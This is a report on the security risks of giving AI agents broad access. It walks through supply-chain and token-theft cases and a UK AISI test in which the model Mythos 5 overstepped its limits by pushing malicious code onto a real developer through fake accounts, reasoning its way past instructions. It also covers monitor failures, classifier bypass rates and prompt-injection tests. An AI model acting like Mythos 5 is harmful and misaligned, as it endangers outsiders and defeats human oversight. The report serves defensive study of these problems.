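Agents often have more access than a task needs because one set of permissions has to cover many tasks. Parkinson and colleagues describe a developer who uses an older type of access token to connect a coding assistant to GitHub, where programmers store their projects. The assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every project the developer can access. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that project alone. A narrower token would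 be enough for this task, but the next task may require changing code, and the one after that may involve another project.

Unneeded access can also accumulate. *MCP-38* notes that tools request more permissions as they gain features, but nobody reduces the permissions when those features disappear.

Some of the best measurements concern skills, packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent so it can do a particular task. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, just under 10%, did more than users' tasks required, either by collecting extra information or by carrying out unnecessary operations.

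That figure describes what skills do, but they may be able to do much more. A skill that keeps to its task could still run with access to all of its user's files. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that skills have a field for listing permissions, but that the field doesn't restrict anything. Phone apps, by contrast, could use only the access they requested, so developers tended to request too much.

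Researchers report far more unneeded access in other kinds of software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, although an agent that logs in with an existing account gets all of that account's permissions. The 1% figure may also exaggerate the problem, because an account can need a permission it rarely uses, such as a backup account's permission to restore files.

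*Lost in Permissions* (2026) found that 1,069 apps for Microsoft 365 requested between one and 32 permissions each. An app that requested 32 may have needed all of them, so the count alone doesn't show whether an app requested too many. None of these studies examined agents in use at companies, so they can't show how much unneeded access a typical agent has.

Unneeded access is more dangerous if agents use it even when no attacker prompts them to. To test whether they do, Parkinson and colleagues' *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges for each task. The ordinary tools were always sufficient, but six of the models still chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of the 544 scenarios. The tasks were artificial, and using a powerful tool doesn't always cause harm. But a model that often picks the more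 powerful tool has more chances to turn an ordinary mistake into a serious one.

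## Cases in which AI tools with broad access caused harm

The models in that experiment chose between tools in invented tasks, so their choices harmed no one. Five documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involved AI and broad access to real systems. Outsiders exploited that access in four of them, and in the fifth, a model used it to attack strangers during a test.

### The Nx package

A coding agent usually runs under its user's account and, unless restricted, can read whatever that user can, including saved tokens for company projects and cloud services. Many programmers had such agents on their computers in August 2025, when attackers tampered with Nx, a free tool for building and testing software.

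Nx is a package, a bundle of ready-made code that other projects build on. Programmers downloaded it about four million times a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). Attackers used a flaw in the project's own automation to steal the token for publishing new versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025). They then published versions that contained malware. The flaw was only five days old, according to BeyondMachines. The malicious versions first appeared on the evening of 26 August and stayed available for just over five hours, writes Kurmi (2025) in *s1ngularity*.

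The malware ran when a programmer installed one of these versions. It collected tokens and other credentials, and it also tried to make AI agents from Google, Anthropic and Amazon, with their built-in protections switched off, search the computer for more. QUIETVAULT, the token-stealing program that Google's analysts saw in real operations, uses installed AI tools similarly.

According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and publishing credentials, and about 20,000 files in the stolen material. This material ended up in public GitHub projects, where other criminals could copy it. Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that more than 6,700 private projects were exposed. The counts come from different sources, but together they suggest that many tokens each gave access to several projects.

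Neither count separates what the AI agents found from what the malware collected by itself. The malware already had the programmer's access, so it could have read the same files without an agent. An agent would mainly have saved the attackers from predicting where each programmer kept valuable files.

Narrower permissions for the agents would have made little difference, because their protections were settings that another program on the same account could switch off. Using the operating system to confine each agent to one project folder would not have confined the malware, which was running outside that folder. Narrower tokens would have helped more. A thief who steals a token limited to one project can reach only that project, and a token that expires after an hour may no longer work by the time the thief tries it. The Nx project could have prevented the attack by keeping its publishing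 token away from any automated job that an outsider could influence.

### From a developer's machine to a whole cloud

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intrusion in which attackers went from a developer's computer to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in less than 72 hours. The attackers combined a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a supplier they trust, with language models that collected credentials automatically.

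This description closely fits the Nx compromise, and the report includes the intrusion in its findings for the second half of 2025. The intrusion probably began with Nx, but the summary doesn't name the package, and the resemblance alone doesn't prove a link. It could also have started with another package. By the end of October, Datadog Security Labs had counted three large attacks of this kind, which together affected more than 500 packages.

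The access that mattered most in this case belonged to an automated build system rather than an AI tool. Companies use such systems to assemble their software and install it in the cloud. The cloud service verified the build system's identity through a standard called OpenID Connect. This is safer than leaving a permanent password in a file, but the company still has to decide what the build system may do once it has access. The attackers abused the cloud service's trust in the build system to become administrators.

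A build system that installs one program needs permission to replace that program, but rarely needs to create administrator accounts or change other people's access. With only the first permission, the attackers could still have done serious harm by installing a malicious version of the program, but they would have needed another weakness to take over everything else.

It's unclear how much AI helped the attackers. Google Cloud writes that they used language models, but in the heading of the same passage it calls the AI-assisted part "attempted". The 72-hour figure alone doesn't show that AI made the attack faster.

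### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat assistant from the software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites to answer visitors and pass promising ones on to sales staff. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so that it could look up and record customers. Each connection relied on a token that let Drift use the business's Salesforce account without anyone logging in again.

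In August 2025, attackers whom Google calls UNC6395 used stolen tokens from the Drift assistant to explore the Salesforce accounts of businesses that had connected Drift to them, and then exported customer data in bulk. The requests came through a connection that the businesses had approved, so they did not trigger the usual login alerts. According to Google Cloud, the attackers also did not immediately demand a ransom, so no ransom note alerted the victims to the theft.

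The tokens worked without the chatbot, so the attackers didn't need to trick it. Even a model that made no mistakes and ignored every planted instruction would not have protected these businesses. They were exposed because of standing access, which stays available whether or not anyone is using it.

Google Cloud advises companies to restrict what connected applications can reach and to watch for unusually large exports. Suppose the dental wholesaler has 20,000 customers and a chat assistant on its website that tells them when their orders will arrive. The assistant needs to look up one order at a time. If its token can open only 200 customer records a day, a thief who uses it unnoticed for ten days gets at most 2,000 records, a tenth of the list. Without that limit, he could copy the whole list in an afternoon. He could still start with the most valuable customers, so the wholesaler should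 also remove access to fields the assistant never uses, such as prices and bank details.

The wholesaler can't control how well its supplier guards the token. A supplier that holds tokens for many businesses is also an attractive target, because one theft can give the thief access to all of their accounts. Each customer can only limit what a thief could do with its own token.

### Production keys in a test system

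AI companies test models and agents in sandboxes, closed environments where software can run code and fail without damaging anything else. The software being tested may still need to call an outside AI service, which requires a key.

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole production keys, which work on the live service, from the sandbox an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. A sandbox can restrict what the software inside it reaches, but it can't restrict how someone uses a key after copying it out.

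A key made for testing would have been much less useful to the thieves. The vendor could have given it a small daily budget, restricted it to the models under test and set it to expire when the test ended. A stricter arrangement keeps the key outside the sandbox. Software in the sandbox sends each request to a separate program, which checks it, adds the key and passes it on. An intruder could still misuse the connection while in the sandbox but couldn't take the key.

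### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, where they had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. But the agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and the institute had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

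In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried and failed to solve the task inside the simulated network. It then noticed that a machine there was contacting GitHub, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). It looked for a project that the machine might download software from and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents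 found and reused accounts it had created.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. It still says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. AISI discovered the attack on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour, but the first unauthorised action was on 25 July.

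An agent that only has to download tools doesn't need to open accounts, publish code or write to strangers. AISI could have copied the necessary tools to a server inside the test and blocked everything else. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, because GitHub hosts both useful tools and the project that Mythos 5 attacked. AISI is now adding to these tests the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

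### Why the model attacked

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once he learned that the agents had internet access and no cyber filters. Those conditions made it possible for the model to attack strangers, but they don't explain why it did so, since most of the runs had the same access and stayed within their limits.

Some of this behavior is explained by an error in the instructions, which in some runs wrongly ruled out the part of the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them. But AISI notes that agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

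In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

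With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that it would. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from roughly 3% to 31%, but even the low end would worry an owner who relies on instructions alone. The researchers note that such limits would normally appear in the main instructions, which a model might follow more reliably than a summary.

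Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning by accepting poor arguments that let it continue its task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is reasonable evidence of a bias, although it relies on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

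The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently when it believes they are real.

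GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might attack more often where those obstacles are missing. This is a good reason to put technical barriers in an agent's way.

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they detected a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its conduct, and the newer models did this much more often. A company can't tell from these results how much safer its agent will be at ordinary work if it switches to a newer model.

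### Permissions, behaviour and ordinary lapses

| Case | Ordinary security lapse | How access affected the possible damage | Part played by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Flawed automation exposed a publishing token | Stolen tokens could open several projects | Helped search victims' computers, to an unknown extent |
| 72-hour intrusion | Attackers got into a developer's computer | A build system's access led to control of the whole cloud | Helped the attackers collect credentials |
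| Salesloft Drift | Attackers obtained the assistant's tokens | The tokens allowed bulk export | None needed |
| GTG-50020 | Live keys were within reach of a test system | The keys worked outside the sandbox | None needed |
| AISI's test | Faulty instructions and no monitoring designed for the test | Open internet access put strangers within reach | Chose the victim and carried out the attack |

In the theft cases, broad access determined how much the attackers could do once they had a credential, not whether they got in. Better security at Nx or Salesloft might have prevented those losses completely, while narrower permissions would have reduced them. But a customer could have narrowed its own permissions without waiting for its suppliers to improve their security.

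The institute's test was different because the open internet access and the model's behaviour were both necessary. The maintainer would not have heard from the model if it had lacked internet access or had respected the limits of its task. It makes no sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame, but only the internet access was fully under the institute's control.

Better monitoring would have reduced the damage in several of these cases. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's NCSC, argues that people have lumped together a number of 2026 test incidents with different causes, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by the same poor arguments that misled the model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor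 would probably have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions. Blocking a connection avoids this problem because the block doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

### How far five cases can support a general claim

These five cases are public because something went wrong. Companies that give their assistants the same access without trouble don't publish reports about it. The cases can therefore show how broad access increases damage, but not how often it does.

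In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four incidents of comparable severity. All four happened in security tests in which somebody told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, compared with nine in 43 runs at the institute.

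Neither rate applies to a company's invoice agent. Most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model could not have attacked anyone in them. The institute's runs combined a hacking task, open internet access and no filters, a mixture few businesses would choose. Anthropic's count could also be too low, since its first search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four.

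There is better evidence on how often attackers use access that companies have given to suppliers. Google Cloud reports that attackers got in through a compromised third-party relationship in 21% of the major cloud incidents that Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. Drift was one example. Tampered software packages accounted for only 3%. These figures include suppliers of every kind, so they support narrower permissions for connected software in general but provide little evidence about AI in particular.

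The benefit of those narrower permissions is also inferred in every case. Nobody has repeated the Drift thefts with restricted tokens to measure the difference. The inference is strong when a limit makes an action technically impossible, as with a token that can't open bank details, and weaker when an attacker could have found a way around the limit. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar organisations that gave their agents different amounts of access.

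None of the five cases involves a successful prompt injection against an ordinary company's own agent, although Anthropic lists prompt injection against widely used AI software among the methods of opportunistic criminals. But the Drift case shows that broad access can be unsafe even when the model behaves well.

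## Limiting what agents and their users can do

The dental wholesaler can decide which accounts its invoice agent uses, which computers the agent can contact and which actions need a person's approval, but it can't improve the model behind the agent. The company that supplies the model can block harmful requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Organisations without agents still have to protect themselves against attackers who use them.

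### Credentials and identities for agents

The quickest way to set up the invoice agent is to let it log in as the sales manager. It can then open everything she can, and the logs record its actions under her name. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on a register. Someone has to keep the register up to date, but the wholesaler's IT employee can then see what the agent did and shut it off without locking the sales manager out.

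An agent with a separate identity still needs narrow permissions, because an attacker can misuse any permissions that identity has. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The agencies also advise replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when a job is finished, so that a key later found in an old file no longer works. Expiry helps less against a fast attacker. A token that lasted a working day would not have stopped the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A one-hour token might have, unless the attacker had already used it to create another account. An agent's credentials should therefore not allow it to create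 accounts or extend its own permissions.

Short-lived credentials also make agents less reliable. An agent on a long job has to obtain new ones along the way, and if the service that issues them fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

### Isolation, outgoing connections and logs

An agent in an isolated environment can run code without reaching the rest of the company's systems. If the invoice agent opens a malicious attachment there, the malware finds that day's invoices but not the customer database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of isolation safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Isolation also doesn't protect whatever the agent needs inside the environment, and every connection to the outside is a possible way out.

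The invoice agent has to contact the mail server, the order system and the bank. If the wholesaler blocks all other connections, a planted instruction can't make the agent upload files to an attacker's website. But the agent could still email them, so the wholesaler also has to limit which addresses the agent can email. Even with a list of approved suppliers, the agent could send one supplier another's prices. Somebody also has to keep the list current, since a supplier that changes its address may get no reply until the new one is added.

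Logs help people discover damage, reverse it and find its cause, though they don't prevent it. An agent that can change its own logs can destroy that evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security fix and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends keeping logs where agents can't alter them and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

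Agents can also produce logs too long and repetitive for anyone to read, and they may act faster than people can follow. Software that pauses an agent after unusual actions can respond in time, although it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Approval fatigue

An organisation can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, based on how much harm each could do, how likely that harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. If the agent made that decision, someone could manipulate it into classifying a fraudulent payment as routine.

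Approval works only if the person reads the request. When people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention, Anthropic calls it approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though the command would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

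The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer who was. But that doesn't explain why testers who had already seen many prompts did worse, since they had no more at stake at the start.

Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

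People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. They may simply want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they notice security problems. The wholesaler could likewise let the agent pay known suppliers within a daily limit and have it ask the manager only about new bank accounts or unusual sums.

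### Checks outside the model

An organisation can also have software review an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default for many users in August 2026, a separate classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action before it runs. The classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually.

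The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six of those it allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943, just under 90%, and missed the other 110.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work.

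Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). These customers may have differed from the others before they adopted it, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it earns more when customers leave agents running longer.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses in the classifier by writing attacks intended to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says the miss rate in normal use would differ, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But an attacker who plants instructions for an agent will also look for the classifier's weak points.

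Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is only weak evidence about the classifier's effect, because just 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of an automatic check was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the companies' versions, which have further protections, and OpenAI has since updated its review system.

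Such a check can enforce least privilege, as it did in one case inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

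Fixed rules are more predictable than a classifier, whose judgements can be wrong. Progent, a research system from 2025, lets developers specify which tools an agent may use and what values it may pass to them. Ordinary code checks every action against those rules, so the wording of a malicious email can't change the result. The wholesaler could write a rule that allows payments only to bank accounts already on its supplier list.

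CaMeL, another 2025 design, also keeps track of where information came from. One model plans the work using only the user's request, while another reads untrusted documents but can't use tools. If a bank account number comes from an emailed invoice, the system keeps the number labeled with that source, and a rule can forbid payments to any number with that label. This doesn't help if the invoice states a false price. Somebody also has to write the rules, and the design works poorly for tasks where the agent must read a document to find out what to do next.

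### What AI providers can do

AI companies can see requests from many customers, so they may notice misuse that no single victim could. They can close accounts, but a ban comes too late if the attacker already has what they wanted. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has therefore added real-time checks to its most capable models to block requests for prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The company is also developing ways to recognise an agent that links many steps of an attack by itself, even if each step looks ordinary.

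Researchers outside the AI companies have also found evidence that such restrictions work. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards hinder beginners and that forum members mostly use mainstream AI products instead of ones made for crime. These users depend on the providers' services, so providers can influence them, but state hackers can more easily build or obtain alternatives.

Deciding which requests to block is harder. A security tester hired by the wholesaler and a thief may both ask how to exploit its remote-access software. Much security work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Allowing all such requests helps attackers directly, but refusing them all deprives defenders of a useful tool while some attackers switch to other models.

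Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model about security and 1,000 of them are criminals. A detector that catches 95% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 criminals and 9,990 innocent users. Closing those accounts would mostly punish innocent people. Blocking a single request does less damage, but it still interrupts legitimate work.

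Verified access is meant to reduce this problem. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic sends riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using its models for that work. Applying takes time, and a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder to prove a professional need than an employee of a large security company.

Professional experience also does not guarantee good intentions. One of the students in Changsha had interned at a security company, and a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed rewards for reporting flaws to companies he was extorting. A verified account would also be more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so providers have to keep monitoring how accounts are used after approving them.

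### Where provider safeguards run out

Attackers sometimes bypass these safeguards. Even perfect safeguards would cover only models that a provider runs itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can see the requests or close an account.

As long as these models remain weaker than the leading ones, safeguards at the leading companies can keep the strongest abilities away from some attackers. But the attacks with ARTEX show that criminals don't always need the strongest model.

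An attacker can also use somebody else's account, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. The owner of a key can limit its spending, set an expiry date, and set an alert for use from unfamiliar addresses. The provider can watch for sudden changes in the account's activity, although a business customer starting a new project may also cause them.

An attacker who loses access to one provider can also move to another, but providers can make this harder by warning each other. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic shares technical evidence and findings with companies and governments. Another provider can use a known server address to find the same attacker, but only until the attacker replaces the server.

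### Patching, logins and detection

Because no provider can stop every attacking agent, potential victims need defences that work whichever model the attacker uses. In an alert dated 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says it has responded to numerous incidents involving tools such as ARTEX. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Like Google, CISA says that such tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the techniques.

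Most of CISA's advice is therefore familiar. It tells organisations to install security updates promptly, starting with the highest-risk flaws. If an update would take too long, or doesn't exist because software makers can't repair flaws as fast as people find them, they should consider taking the system offline or adding another protection. The wholesaler could let only employees' registered laptops connect to its remote-access software. An agent searching the internet on Wednesday then couldn't use the flaw that the IT employee plans to fix on Saturday, but employees could no longer log in from a borrowed computer.

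CISA also recommends a second login check that resists phishing, such as a physical security key that works only on the genuine website. With such a key required, the intruder who got the sales manager's password couldn't have logged in with the password alone. But a caller who can persuade the help desk to reset a password might also persuade it to register a new key. Anthropic reports that the Russian group GTG-20006 got into cloud email accounts mainly by abusing legitimate sign-in processes. A check that only protects against fake websites may not stop such an attack, so companies should also disable sign-in methods they don't need.

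If an intruder gets in, boundaries inside the network can limit where they go next. CISA advises that public-facing systems have access only to the internal resources they need. The wholesaler's web server, for example, may need to check stock levels but not reach the backups. Setting up these boundaries takes testing, because they can break old programs whose connections nobody has documented.

Organisations also need behavioural detection, because AI agents can rebuild malware to avoid file signatures. Some of GTG-20006's malware stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so new signatures would not have reached it.

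CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for a particular system. If the wholesaler's order server normally exchanges small messages with 40 suppliers, several gigabytes sent to an unknown address would stand out, whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. But a new backup service might set off the same alarm, and an intruder who copies a little data each day may not. The wholesaler's own agents may also work in fast bursts, which makes them harder to tell from an attacker's unless they have separate identities.

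Somebody must have permission to respond if the company is to act in time. CISA advises organisations to choose people in advance who can take approved and tested steps, such as disconnecting a server. The wholesaler could give this authority to an outside security service that is staffed at night. If the service disconnected a system because of a false alarm, the wholesaler might be unable to take orders until morning, so it needs to decide beforehand which systems the service may disconnect.

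### Official guidance on agents

The joint guidance on agents is dated 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first on this subject from the Five Eyes, the alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that pays the wholesaler's suppliers. But the guidance is advisory, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

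US agencies issued two more voluntary documents in October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes one as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments where developers test AI models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the other lists ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents.

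The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing more detailed technical standards. In February 2026, it published a concept paper on how to identify agents, control their access and record their actions, and invited comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since added a summary of the comments to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre is still collecting feedback and has not issued a finished guide.

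NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. (NIST uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term.) As of 20 October 2026, the only draft outline on the page was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as suit them.

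Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what customers require from suppliers. Crowell & Moring advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks. Both firms sell legal advice, but their point is plausible. A hospital that buys an agent could write the joint guidance into the contract, which would make it binding on the supplier.

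Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA cites, has more legal force because such directives are compulsory for federal civilian agencies. Private companies can use it as a guide. It covers how to prioritise security updates and does not specifically address what agents may do.

### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

The main objection to all these limits is that companies want agents to handle work nobody has planned in detail. An agent that can only read invoices can't find out why a delivery is late, and somebody has to take the time to grant each new permission. If the limits are too annoying, people will remove them, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

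This is a good argument against constant interruptions, but a weaker one against limits on access. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, with no way to change the version customers use, can run for hours without asking for approval. The wholesaler's invoice agent can likewise do its job just as well without access to the customer database. The auto mode results also suggest that security can improve with fewer prompts if a good automatic check replaces them.

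Companies can also add permissions gradually. ASD (2026), the Australian agency that published the joint guidance, advised organisations in July to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more freedom and access. The wholesaler could let its agent draft payments for three months, compare the drafts with what the manager would have paid, and then allow small payments to known suppliers. Three months without an error wouldn't show how the agent responds to an attack, so the payment limit should stay.

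Better limits on agents might even lead to wider use. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers what companies and others told the US government about securing agents. Respondents widely agreed that security concerns were a barrier to adopting agents. They also agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

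Some tasks need broad access. An agent that investigates faults across a network has to read information from many systems. The company can give it read-only access and issue a temporary credential when a person approves a repair. Waiting for approval will delay some urgent repairs. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts such losses in its guidance, which advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive, low-value process is necessary before giving it to an agent.

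A limit is worth its cost if it prevents a larger expected loss. At a hypothetical company, narrower permissions cost ten hours of staff time a month at $40 an hour, or $4,800 a year. If they reduce the damage from a serious accident from $1 million to $20,000, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of such an accident is above about one in 200.
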